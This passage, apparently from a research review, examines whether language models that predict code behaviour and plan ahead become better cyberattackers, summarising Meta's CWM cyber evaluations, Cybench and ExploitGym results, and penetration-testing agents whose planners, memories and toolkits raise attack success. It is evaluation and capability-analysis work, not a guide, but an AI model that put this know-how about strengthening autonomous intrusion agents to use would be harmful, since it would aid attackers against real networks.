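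The worst results came from a routine in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks of connected points. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and none of the 60 that asked for the values of variables. No other model answered any correctly. This routine was the only library code in the test, so the result is too little to judge library code in general. But intruders deal with that kind of software far more than with contest solutions.

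Over all four questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with a lot of reasoning and 25.2% with the minimum. Needing that much reasoning could make lookahead very slow, as the researchers allowed up to an hour for each answer.

### Running the program is not predicting it

*Codoku* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, working as a coding agent, solved all 1,600 CruxEval tasks, which include both predicting outputs and predicting inputs. The agent had each complete program and could run it, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model can predict what code does. The same caution applies to any cyber test in which the agent can run programs and read the results.

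A written trace, by contrast, is a prediction, because the model produces it without running any code. Researchers can check it line by line against an actual run, but a correct trace doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

A model might also track a program's state without writing it down. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations, which could represent the values of the program's variables. The low scores with minimal reasoning suggest that models can't do much of this on difficult programs, but don't rule it out, so researchers have looked for it directly.

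### What probes have found

The usual method is to train a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from the model's activations. An early example is *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023), which trained a small language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text contained the grids from before and after each program ran, followed by the program, but not the grids in between. As the model wrote new programs, a probe estimated the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing an obstacle. One type of probe was about 79% accurate.

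Jin and Rinard tested whether the activations contained only a list of the commands so far, from which the probe had learned to work out the robot's position. They gave the commands new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward, and trained a new probe on the same activations to recover where the robot would be under the new rules. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probe should have done as well as the original, but it reached only about 67%.

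The 12-point drop is good evidence that the model had learned something about what the commands really did. But 67% is high for rules the model had never seen, so a fair amount of the original 79% may have come from the probe rather than the model. The programs also had no loops or branches, and the model was writing them itself rather than predicting what someone else's code would do.

Even a fair probe shows only that information is present. The model may not use it, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out in a study of shuffling tasks similar to Rahmani's. Researchers test whether it does with activation patching, in which they copy some of the activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes.

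Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, combined the two methods. They tested 16 models on 24,300 short Python programs, each with a single digit as its answer. A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, the researchers checked whether a probe could read the correct digit from the activations. They also moved those activations into a prompt without the program and checked whether the model's remaining layers could produce the digit.

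In the main model studied, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the answer on average 10.7 layers before the model could use it, which is more than a third of the model's depth. Sometimes the model could never use it. With one function call, the model reached a usable answer and kept it to the end in 61.1% of cases. With three nested calls, this fell to 2.5%. The probe's results alone would not have revealed this drop, because the probe could still read the answer about as early as before.

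The model also sometimes reached a usable answer that later layers then changed. When Chen, Guo and colleagues put the earlier activations back at a later layer in these cases, the model gave the correct answer 47.8% of the time on average. The activations evidently played a causal part in those cases, which a probe alone could not have shown.

Probes can also measure something other than what they are meant to. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, June 2026) tried to predict from a model's activations whether code it had not yet written would be correct. Longer prompts may describe harder problems, so a probe that appears to detect future mistakes could just be measuring prompt length. The remedy is to subtract whatever length alone can predict and see what is left. Even then, a model could predict that a program is likely to be wrong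 without being able to predict what it will do.

Patching has limits too. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) applies it to code that contains contradictory clues about what the code does. The paper warns that a successful patch shows that some activations contributed to an answer in one set-up, but doesn't reveal the model's whole method.

Jin and Rinard's model and the one that Chen, Guo and colleagues studied most closely are both small, and the programs in both studies were a few lines long. The companies behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini do not let outsiders examine their models' activations, so the public evidence that these models can predict what code does comes from their written answers.

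## Did a model trained to predict code do better at cyberattack tests?

On the cyberattack tests Meta ran, CWM did about as well as other models that anyone can download. The tests were too small, and the models too different, to show whether training on execution helped. Meta also published an ablation that isolates the effect of this training much better, but it measured software repair, not attacks.

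### What the training data changed

The ablation in *CWM* used models with 8 billion parameters, a quarter of CWM's size. Meta trained one model on 6 trillion tokens, then trained four copies of it on another trillion tokens each. The first copy got none of the special data. The second got records of changes programmers had proposed to GitHub projects, the third got those records and execution traces, and the fourth got both of these and records of an agent working in software environments.

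The researchers tested each version on CruxEval and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model solves by changing a project's code. They also measured how well each version predicted records of an agent working on those problems.

| Special data in training | CruxEval outputs | CruxEval inputs | Error on agent records (lower is better) | Problems repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
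| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 0.39 | 14.6% |
| Proposed changes | 44.6% | 45.8% | 0.37 | 18.6% |
| Proposed changes and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 0.38 | 18.4% |
| Proposed changes, traces and agent records | 74.5% | 54.8% | 0.29 | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised the score for predicting outputs by 29 points but barely changed the repair score. The two repair scores, 18.6% and 18.4%, differ by one problem in 500. Adding agent records raised the repair score to 22.1% and had little effect on output prediction.

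The error on agent records followed the same pattern, staying between 0.37 and 0.39 until the researchers added agent records to the training, when it fell to 0.29. If this is the usual measure, an average over tokens in natural-logarithm units, the typical probability the model gave the correct next token rose from about 68% to 75%. Training on traces had made the model much better at predicting single programs but no better at predicting what happens when an agent works on a whole project.

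Getting much better at predicting what single programs do didn't help with repair, so it may do little for cyberattacks either. An intruder, like an agent repairing a project, has to navigate unfamiliar software, run commands and react to the results. Training on how an environment responds seems more promising, because the agent records did help.

But skill at repairing bugs may be a poor measure of skill at attacking. Lin and colleagues found that coding agents fixed bugs about as well without running a project's tests as with running them, so repair may not depend much on knowing exactly what code does. Attacks that rely on a program's precise behaviour could depend more on that knowledge.

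The improvement from agent records is also hard to interpret. The records include the agent's decisions, which came from two much larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen3-235B. The small model may have repaired more problems because it had learned how computers respond, or because it was imitating better decisions than its own. If anything, the training favoured imitation, because the researchers left out about half of the computer's responses, which they found repetitive, when they calculated the model's error. The ablation did not include a version trained only on the responses, which would help to separate these explanations.

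It also did not include a version with agent records but no traces. The traces might have made the agent records more useful, even though they did not improve repair on their own.

Chance may also have contributed to the 3.7-point gap in repair scores. With 500 problems, each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, and two independent scores would differ by at least 3.7 points by chance roughly one time in seven. The evidence is somewhat stronger than that because every version was tested on the same problems and the error on agent records also fell.

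Finally, the four versions skipped reinforcement learning, the last stage of CWM's own training, so the ablation can't show whether world models improve it. *CWM* argues that they should, because an agent that already knows how its environment behaves can concentrate on learning which actions lead to rewards.

### How Meta tested CWM's cyber skills

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, published in May 2026, covers the tests that the company ran before it released CWM in September 2025. Meta wanted to know whether releasing CWM would give attackers something new, so it compared CWM with three popular and capable models that anyone could already download: its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Meta did not set out to test whether training on code execution had made CWM a better attacker.

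All four models ran as agents in the same simple scaffold, with two tools, a command line and Python. Each model had ten attempts at each task, with 15 minutes for each, and Meta counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A separate multiple-choice test, WMDP-Cyber, measured what the models knew about attacking computer systems.

| Model | Knowledge test | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) | Practice machines compromised (of 10) | Steps completed on those machines | Native-code tasks solved (of 12) |
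|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 63.6% | 10 | 0 | 41.0% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 | 0 | 41.9% | 2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 | 0 | 53.7% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 | 0 | 54.2% | 1 |

The only clear differences are on the knowledge test, where CWM scored lower than Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick. That test has enough questions to keep the margin of error to about two points either way. CWM's lower score may be partly deliberate, since *CWM* mentions that Meta applied "cybersecurity protections" to some of the training data. However, models with higher knowledge scores didn't reliably solve more tasks. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest knowledge score and solved the fewest Cybench tasks.

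### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploiting software flaws, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) and miscellaneous skills. The researchers rated each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without guidance along the way, the best models in 2024 could solve only tasks that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less.

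CWM had no such guidance. Based on the percentages Meta reports, it solved 7 of 14 easy tasks, 2 of 18 medium ones and 1 of 8 hard ones. The best of the four models, gpt-oss-120b, solved 9 easy tasks, 2 medium ones and no hard ones. Meta notes that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a task instead of attempting it, which Meta calls a soft refusal, so its score may understate what it could do.

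Predicting what code does would probably help most with reverse engineering. But only 6 of the 40 tasks are of this type, and Meta did not break down CWM's results by task type.

Other features of Cybench also make it a weak test of foresight. The agent often has the target's code. In one web task that Zhang and colleagues describe, it gets a copy of the application identical to the one on the target server except for the hidden string. The agent can run this copy and see what happens, so it has less need to predict. The task also sets the goal, so it hardly tests strategy.

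Meta's scoring makes differences in foresight even harder to see. An agent that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and an agent that succeeds on 80% is almost certain to. Their scores would be nearly the same, although the second agent is four times as reliable. Meta justifies the ten attempts by saying that real attackers have many opportunities. That is reasonable for judging risk, but it makes the score less suitable for testing whether a model chooses well the first time.

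### Practice machines and native code

The ten practice machines came from Hack The Box, a website where people learn to break into computer systems by attacking virtual machines set up for the purpose. Meta gave the agent a lot of help, describing the target, naming the types of weakness present and listing the intermediate steps. If the agent failed a step, Meta supplied the correct result and let it go on to the next.

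No model fully compromised any of the machines. The step scores average each model's best attempt at each of the ten machines, so they tend to overstate typical performance. Meta describes CWM's partial completion rate as significantly lower than its peers', but gpt-oss-120b was less than a percentage point ahead, and the report gives no margins of error for any of the agent tests.

Meta suggests that the models failed because a full intrusion requires an agent to keep track of context and build on earlier steps. That is probably true of full intrusions, but it doesn't explain the step scores very well. Meta supplied the result of every failed step, so an early mistake did not have to ruin later steps. The models still completed only about half of the steps or fewer, so many individual steps were too hard for them. The scores are also a poor measure of strategy, because the testers had already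 planned the steps.

The remaining test consisted of 12 private tasks on native code, which a computer's processor runs directly. The agent had to find a flaw in a program and use it, in most cases to run its own code on another machine. Every model solved one or two of the easy tasks and none of the others. Meta explains the failures without separating CWM from the other models. It says the models had trouble managing long sequences of steps and could not go beyond well-documented techniques. They also guessed too much because they rarely used debuggers, tools that show what a program is doing as it runs.

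An agent that could accurately predict a program's behaviour should need to guess less. But CWM's traces came from Python, and the native-code tasks use C and C++, where a program manages its memory much more directly. *CWM* leaves other programming languages to future work. The model's poor result on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about what training on traces of native code might do.

### What the comparison can show

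CWM solved 10 of the 40 Cybench tasks (25%). With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 14% to 40%, which includes the scores of all three peers. Another model would have to solve about 19 tasks for a simple statistical test to distinguish it from CWM. Training on execution could have raised CWM's score from 7 tasks to 10, an improvement of more than 40%, but Cybench has too few tasks to detect a difference of that size.

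The smaller tests are even less precise. A model that compromises none of ten machines could still succeed on up to 30% of similar machines.

More tasks would not solve the main problem, which is that the four models differ in many other ways. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters to CWM's 32 billion, although it uses only 35 billion of them for each token. CWM and gpt-oss-120b are reasoning models, while Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick are not. The companies also trained their models on different data. CWM matched a much larger model on Cybench, which could mean that training on execution data helps. But CWM had the advantage of reasoning and still did not score higher, so the results also fit the view that execution data adds little.

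A general-purpose model of CWM's size, such as Qwen3-32B, would have been a more informative comparison. *CWM* does compare the two on Terminal-Bench, where an agent carries out complex jobs by typing commands in the kind of environment where an intruder works. CWM scored 26.3% and Qwen3-32B 15.5%, but the two models ran in different scaffolds, which can make a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30.0% in the scaffold that CWM used and 49.0% in another.

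The scaffold may also have lowered CWM's scores in the cyber tests. On SWE-bench Verified, CWM solved 53.9% of the problems with the tools it had trained with, 42.1% when it could use only the command line, and 37.6% in a minimal scaffold called Mini-SWE-Agent. Meta modelled its cyber scaffold on Mini-SWE-Agent. The other models may have scored lower in it too, but they had not trained with CWM's tools, so the lack of those tools should not have affected them.

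The published instructions for the cyber agent do not ask it to predict the result of a command before running it. CWM may therefore have had a useful ability that it seldom applied. *CWM* leaves planning with models that predict what code does to future research. It compares these models today to language models before researchers learned to have them reason step by step, when much of their ability went unused. The comparison may be right, but it is still unproven.

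The four versions from the ablation differ only in their training data, so running them on the same security tasks would answer the question more directly. But models with 8 billion parameters might solve too few of the tasks to allow a comparison, in which case the test would need easier tasks or larger models.

### What "moderate" risk means

Meta concluded that CWM's cyber capabilities posed a "moderate" risk, the lowest of three levels in its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), which sets out when it would release a model. A moderate-risk model would not significantly help an attacker carry out any of the framework's threat scenarios. A high-risk model would provide significant help, and Meta would not release it without reducing the risk. A critical-risk model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta would stop developing it if it could not reduce the risk.

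The framework describes two outcomes in cybersecurity:

- **Cyber 1:** an AI system carries out a complete attack on a company-sized network that follows good security practice, with up-to-date software and more than a password needed to log in.
- **Cyber 2:** an AI system finds critical flaws in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can find and fix them. The framework has in mind flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find.

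Meta tested CWM for abilities that a model would need before it could bring about either outcome, and did not try to simulate the outcomes themselves. For Cyber 1, the framework's example is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag tasks at a professional level, and a model that solves a quarter of Cybench in ten attempts is well short of that. These tests are a sensible way to rule out a danger, but they could not establish one, because a model could solve every task in Cybench and still fail against a real company.

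The rating also involves judgement. According to the framework, evaluations can't yet provide definitive numerical measures of uplift, so senior staff make the final decision with advice from experts. CWM's rating was based mostly on a comparison with models already available. Training on execution could therefore have improved CWM a great deal and the rating would still have been moderate, as long as CWM did not become more capable than those models.

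Meta names three limits of its tests. They covered only part of cybersecurity, with too little on long attacks, cloud systems and dealing with deception. The agent had two basic tools, and a better scaffold may have brought out abilities that the tests missed. None of the tests took place in a realistic company network, with software to detect intruders, barriers between machines and defenders who respond. Without a defender, the agent's mistakes had few consequences, so foresight mattered less.

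Meta also did no malicious fine-tuning, or retraining a model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful skills. It assumed the attacker would not be an expert in language models. Many criminals are not, but anyone can download CWM's parameters, so one expert could retrain the model and share the result. Meta acknowledges a fuller assessment would include such retraining.

### Where the scores stand now

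Cybench has since become too easy. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, gives Muse Spark's score as 65.4% on the first attempt and 79.0% within ten attempts. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, from July 2026, lists 92.9% and 97.0% for the next version. It also lists first-attempt scores of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CWM scored 25% with ten attempts.

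The newer models had better test conditions. Muse Spark could work for up to 24 hours on each attempt, and it continued to solve tasks for several hours. Meta had found that giving CWM and its peers more than 15 minutes made almost no difference, so the short limit probably did little to hurt CWM's results. Weaker models seem to run out of useful things to try, while stronger ones can use the extra time. On the hardest tasks, Muse Spark 1.1 typically wrote between 240,000 and 360,000 tokens before it succeeded, around two to three times as much text as CWM can handle at once. Muse Spark's scaffold got around this kind of limit by summarising earlier work whenever the record grew too long.

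Meta also tested a version of Muse Spark 1.1 that had not learned to refuse harmful requests, so one of the doubts about the CWM results does not apply here. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions so that models would be unlikely to have seen the tasks in training, but models trained in 2025 or 2026 may well have seen published solutions. Meta reviewed Muse Spark's successful attempts, found a few on two tasks that relied on such solutions, and marked them as failures. Such a review can catch a model that looks up an answer during the test, but it is much harder to detect when a model remembers the answer from training.

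Meta now uses Cybench only to decide which models go on to harder tests. After those tests, the company could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 posed a high cyber risk before safeguards, though it judged the risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower. These ratings are not directly comparable with CWM's because Meta has replaced its old framework. Under the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, rather than whether it would "uniquely enable" one. The framework also commits Meta to testing models at their strongest, with the scaffolds and tools that users would have.

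In ExploitGym, one of the harder tests, a model gets a known flaw in real software and has to produce a working attack. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 5 of the 869 tasks within two hours, despite its near-perfect score on Cybench. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216 in the same time, although the two companies used different settings. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the best at predicting what programs do in the October 2026 test on contest programs. This is weak evidence that the two abilities are linked, because a model that is stronger in general would likely lead on both.

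Muse Spark's improvement on CyberGym offers more suggestive evidence. CyberGym is a public set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Muse Spark's score rose from 43.5% to 59.0% between the two versions. Meta examined the records and found that when the older version failed, it had typically tried many inputs that never reached the flawed code. The newer version more often worked out a suitable input directly and needed fewer tries. Better prediction of how a program handles its input would produce this pattern, but so would better knowledge of common file formats, and Meta did not test which of the two caused it.

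Observing code as it ran also seemed to help. Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 73% of the attempts in which it used a debugger, compared with 57% of the others. But it used one in fewer than a tenth of its attempts, and may have chosen the tasks where a debugger was most likely to work.

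## Which experiments have tested planning separately from other skills?

Several experiments have added planning to a security agent, or removed it, while keeping the same underlying model. Most found that planning helped. None varied how well the agent could predict what code does. Meta's ablation of training data did vary this, but it measured software repair rather than attacks.

A test of planning alone would compare two agents with the same language model, tools, task and amount of computation, only one of which predicts the result of each option before choosing. Planning uses extra tokens, which tend to improve results by themselves, so the other agent should use as many tokens on something else, such as describing its options. Both agents should also have the same information about attacks. If a planner comes with a list of proven attack steps, a better score could come from either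 the list or the planning.

Researchers could also vary how accurate the predictions are. If an agent uses its predictions, it should do worse as they become less accurate. The experiment with the key and the door on a small grid tested this, but the security experiments did not.

### A defender that practises on predicted attacks

Learned world models are most developed in cyber defence. In *CyberWorld*, Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained a defender largely on attacks that it predicted itself. The defender protects a simulated company network by placing decoys, which are fake machines meant to attract the attacker. It receives alerts from its detectors and the state of its own machines, but not what the attacker is doing. After each simulated attack, a neural network uses the records to learn how the state of the company network changes, and the defender then practises on predicted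 sequences of 15 steps. It earns points when the attacker touches a decoy and loses many more points if it deploys too many decoys.

The researchers counted how many simulator steps each defender needed before its average score passed that of a simple rule that deploys decoys and then stops. The two baselines learned directly from experience, without a world model. One was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had up to 3.2 million steps. The other, a matched baseline, also used PPO but received the same map of the network as CyberWorld and had the same limit of 52,500 steps.

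These results are from a network of 15 machines, with three runs for each entry. The last two columns give the share of later attacks in which the defender beat the rule.

| Attacker | Steps needed: PPO | Steps needed: matched baseline | Steps needed: CyberWorld | Later success: matched baseline | Later success: CyberWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts servers | 3,078,400 (1 run of 3) | 25,875 (2 of 3) | 3,600 | 28% | 49% |
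| Disrupts servers, following the network's layout | 2,310,400 (2 of 3) | 4,017 | 5,525 (2 of 3) | 23% | 30% |
| Steals data | 2,630,400 (2 of 3) | 11,367 | 4,600 | 12% | 32% |
| Steals data, following the network's layout | never | 9,117 | 15,750 | 17% | 37% |

Against the three attackers where PPO reached the target, it needed roughly 400 to 850 times as much experience as CyberWorld. The paper's abstract emphasises this comparison, but the world model can't explain most of the difference, because the matched baseline was quicker than CyberWorld against two of the four attackers. The better input and the scoring may each explain some of it. The researchers evaluated PPO at intervals over 30 attacks, whereas the other defenders passed as soon as their average over ten training attacks was high enough, so a short lucky run could be enough to pass.

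The world model's benefit was clearer later in training, when CyberWorld still beat the simple rule more often than the matched baseline did, mainly because the baseline kept deploying too many decoys. Against the first attacker in the table, the baseline broke the decoy limit 221 times per 100 attacks late in training, while CyberWorld broke it 1.7 times. Even so, CyberWorld lost to the simple rule in more than half of its later attacks. It also struggled on larger networks. With 100 machines, it passed the target in only 4 of 12 runs before reaching the step limit.

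Masukawa and colleagues also tested the model's predictions directly. The model was shown four steps of an attack it had not trained on, then had to predict the rest without seeing any more. It tracked the machines' general condition but often failed to predict that the attacker would reach a new machine, and it missed many of the times the attacker touched a decoy. The defender had still learned to pass the target, which fits the finding from the grid that some prediction errors do little harm.

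CyberWorld uses its predictions to train a defender, and its experiment shows that predicted experience can help a defender learn. The experiment doesn't test lookahead, because the trained defender acts without comparing the predicted results of its options.

### An agent that compares responses before acting

The incident-response agent described earlier, from *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (February 2026), does use lookahead. It runs on a 14-billion-parameter language model that the researchers trained further on 50,000 examples of incidents. It treats recovery from an attack as a checklist of six items, such as whether the attack has been contained and whether services are running again. At each step, it simulates three recoveries for each of three possible actions and compares the actions by their average recovery length. When the real alerts differ a lot from its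 predictions, GPT-5.2 helps it revise its guess about the attacker.

The model predicted the whole checklist correctly in 98% of 17,600 test cases. High accuracy was easier to reach because the items can only change from "no" to "yes" and most actions affect few of them. Alerts were harder to predict. The researchers scored these predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing alerts and predicting ones that never occur. The model scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on four common attack patterns, but only 0.57 on normal activity, where the alerts are false alarms and follow no pattern.

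The agent's recoveries were up to 23% shorter than those of much larger general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But only the agent had special training for this task. The paper's ablation isolates planning better, because it removes planning and keeps everything else. Recovery took longer without planning, and the researchers rank planning and the special training as the two most important parts of the system. Removing the comparison between predicted and real alerts made less difference. The researchers suggest this is because most test incidents needed only about five actions, which left the agent little time to benefit from correcting itself.

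Even this ablation did not hold computing power fixed. Simulating nine recoveries at every step requires a lot of computation, and the agent took an average of 20 minutes to plan five actions. The recovery times were based on counts of actions rather than elapsed time. Each action counted as one unit, or two if GPT-5.2 judged it unnecessary, and a failed recovery counted as 20. GPT-5.2 had also advised the agent during planning, so it was not a fully independent judge.

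### What carries over to attackers

Masukawa and colleagues give a formula for how a network changes when two sides act on it. If the defender takes action a in state s, the probability that the next state is s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ M(s′ | s, a, b) π(b)

The sum is over the attacker's possible actions, b, and π(b) is the probability that the attacker chooses b. M describes how the software and the network respond to both sides' actions. An attacker can use the same formula with the roles swapped, so that π describes the defenders. A language model that predicts what code does then supplies part of M.

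The paper also proves a limit on how wrong a plan's predicted value can be:

error in value ≤ 2γR/(1 − γ)² × (error in M + error in π)

Here R is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The experiments used a γ of 0.997. At that value the limit is informative only if the two errors add up to less than about 0.3%, so it is not a practical guarantee. But it shows that being right about the software doesn't cancel out being wrong about the other side.

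Attackers also have less information than defenders. CyberWorld's defender gets a map of the network before the attack starts, and the incident-response agent gets a description of the system and its logs. An intruder usually has to discover this information. The incident-response agent can also correct its predictions when it sees the alerts, whereas an intruder often can't tell whether an action has triggered an alert.

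An intruder would also need a realistic copy of the network to practise on, because CyberWorld's fastest runs took about 3,600 steps, or 72 simulated attacks. Some of what a model learns could still transfer between networks, because many companies use the same software. The defence results are therefore more encouraging for attackers who know a lot about their target or face common systems than for those entering an unfamiliar network.

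### Adding a planner to a language model

Direct evidence about attack planning comes from research on automated penetration testing. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers. One benchmark in the survey splits attacks into stages and scores language models on 346 separate tasks. The average score was 0.41 out of 1, and decision-making was the weakest stage. But most benchmarks record only whether an attack succeeded. He, Dong and colleagues warn that such scores can't show whether a system reasons better or has adapted to the benchmark.

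*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison because it keeps the model fixed and adds one component at a time. It starts with GPT-5.2 and basic access to a computer, then adds better tools, a planner and a memory. The planner estimates how hard each possible route will be, partly by predicting how many steps remain, and drops routes that look unpromising. The memory records what the agent has found.

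| Version | Web security tasks solved (of 104) | Practice machines fully compromised (of 13) | Machines compromised on a company-style network (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tools and planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With tools, planner and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Tools helped most on the web tasks, which usually take one to three steps. They made no difference on the company-style network, where attacks take five to ten steps, but the planner and the memory each added one machine out of five. This fits the idea that planning matters more in longer attacks. However, one extra machine is much weaker evidence than the planner's nine-point gain on the web tasks, where results usually varied by two or three points between runs.

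The order in which the researchers added the components may also matter. They tested the planner only with the better tools already in place, so the table doesn't show what effect it would have without them.

Extra computing probably doesn't explain the system's lead on the web tasks, since the full version made 23% fewer calls to the model than competing systems did on average. On the company-style network it made 18% more calls, so extra computing may have contributed there.

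Deng and colleagues also compared the full system with an older one, PentestGPT, on the 13 practice machines. PentestGPT tried an average of 3.2 routes per machine and took 12.4 steps before changing course, while the new system tried 7.8 routes and changed course after 5.1 steps. Much of the planner's benefit therefore seems to come from giving up sooner on routes that aren't working. Doing so is closer to a strategic decision than to tactical foresight, and it doesn't require predicting in detail what a program will do.

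Giving up early can also be a mistake. The full system failed to compromise only one practice machine, which ran a custom game service with no public documentation. The planner gave up on the right route after three failed attempts because its estimates could not distinguish a hopeless task from an unfamiliar one. Better predictions of how the service would respond might have helped, but nobody tested this.

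In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) put the planning outside the language model. Their system, CheckMate, uses ordinary planning software to work out which actions are possible, based on descriptions of what each action needs and what it changes. A language model chooses among these actions and carries them out. The descriptions amount to a simple world model written largely by people. When an action's effects can't be described in advance, the system waits for the result and then updates its plan.

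The researchers compared CheckMate with Claude Code on 120 practice targets with known weaknesses. CheckMate gained an interactive session on the target in 88% of attempts, and the paper reports an improvement of more than 20% in the success rate. On 20 targets that both systems could compromise, CheckMate averaged 7.75 minutes and $0.68, less than half of Claude Code's time and cost. When the researchers repeated each task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded all three times on only 75% of the tasks.

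CheckMate's actions came with ready-made instructions for specialised tools, so it differed from Claude Code in more than planning. To separate the effects of planning and tool knowledge, Wang, Shi and colleagues tested one version of Claude Code that could look up information about such tools and another that kept a structured plan. These two versions, the original Claude Code and CheckMate each broke into all 20 test targets at least once, but CheckMate was the fastest and cheapest. The outside planner therefore seems to have made attacks more efficient than extra knowledge alone could, but the results on these 20 targets don't show that it made new attacks possible.

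### Keeping a record of what the agent knows

An agent can also plan badly because it has forgotten something. Deng and colleagues studied 200 failed attempts by older systems and attributed 58% to problems with planning and keeping track of information, and the rest to missing tools or knowledge. The most common planning problem was forgetting earlier discoveries, which accounted for 18% of all the failures.

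*Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Intentest, which stores confirmed facts about the target outside the language model and links them to the actions they make possible. Intentest solved 30 of 34 web security challenges, while the best competing system solved 15 and Claude Code solved 14. Intentest solved nine of the 12 hardest challenges, and Claude Code solved none of them.

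The paper concludes that the structured record was the decisive factor, but its ablation kept the record and removed the component that suggests promising next steps based on what the agent has learned. The evidence for the record comes from comparing Intentest with other systems, which differ from it in many ways. A better test would compare Intentest with a version of itself that uses an ordinary written log instead.

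The ablation is more useful as a test of guidance about the next step. Without the suggestions, Intentest solved the same challenges but needed more rounds of choosing an action and reading its result. The average rose from 7 to 11 rounds over all the challenges it solved, and from 9.4 to 18.3 on the hard ones. The limit was 40 rounds, which left room for many failed attempts. This fits the earlier argument that foresight mostly saves time when failed attempts have few consequences. With a limit of 15 rounds, or a defender who reacted to mistakes, the same suggestions might have changed which challenges it solved.

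### Do stronger models need outside planning less?

If adding a planner improves an agent's results, the model's own planning was probably limiting them, at least on those tasks. A later model may not have that limitation. The simplest way to find out is to add the same planner to models of different strengths and see whether the benefit shrinks as the models get stronger.

*Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) roughly separated planning from other skills in three older models. In PentestGPT, the model writes and updates its own list of tasks. The researchers replaced this list with a fixed structure of recognised attack steps, from which the model had to choose. They tested both methods on ten practice machines with 103 subtasks. Llama-3-8B, a small model, completed 13.5% of the subtasks with its own list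 and 71.8% with the fixed structure. Gemini 1.5 rose from 16.5% to 72.8%. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, rose only from 75.7% to 78.6%, a difference of three subtasks.

GPT-4 could still have improved by 24 points, so a score near the maximum doesn't fully explain its small gain. The fixed structure mostly helped GPT-4 by saving queries, since the model needed about three times as many when it made its own plan.

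The weaker models may have planned less badly than their large gains suggest. On one easy machine, Llama stopped after six queries with one of six subtasks complete. It may have been unable to keep its task list in order, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong attack. Besides giving the weaker models a way to plan, the fixed structure gave them expert knowledge about which steps usually follow one another.

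Other research takes the opposite approach, helping with execution while leaving most of the planning to the model. *Incalmo* (Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that lets a language model choose broad actions and then handles the technical details. According to Anthropic, which worked on it with Carnegie Mellon University, researchers tested six models on ten simulated networks with 25 to 50 machines each. With the toolkit, models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four. Without it, the best result was a single stolen file.

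In a larger set of tests, the system reached valuable data on 37 of 40 networks. With the toolkit, even small models succeeded on most of the networks, and having the toolkit mattered more than model size. This suggests that many models could already choose a workable sequence of broad actions and failed mainly at carrying it out. But the toolkit also made planning easier, because a plan with a few broad actions has fewer steps that can go wrong than one with hundreds of commands. The networks had no active defenders, and the developers had built some of the tools with these tests in mind.

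By January 2026, a newer model needed the toolkit less. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard tools. On one of them, a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, it stole all the simulated personal data. Anthropic says the older Sonnet 3.5 misdiagnosed the situation there and gave up, while Sonnet 4.5 followed a deliberate plan from reconnaissance to theft. The newer model also immediately recognised a publicly known weakness and wrote working code to exploit it without looking anything up. Better knowledge and better execution could explain much of this improvement, so the result is weak evidence about planning alone.

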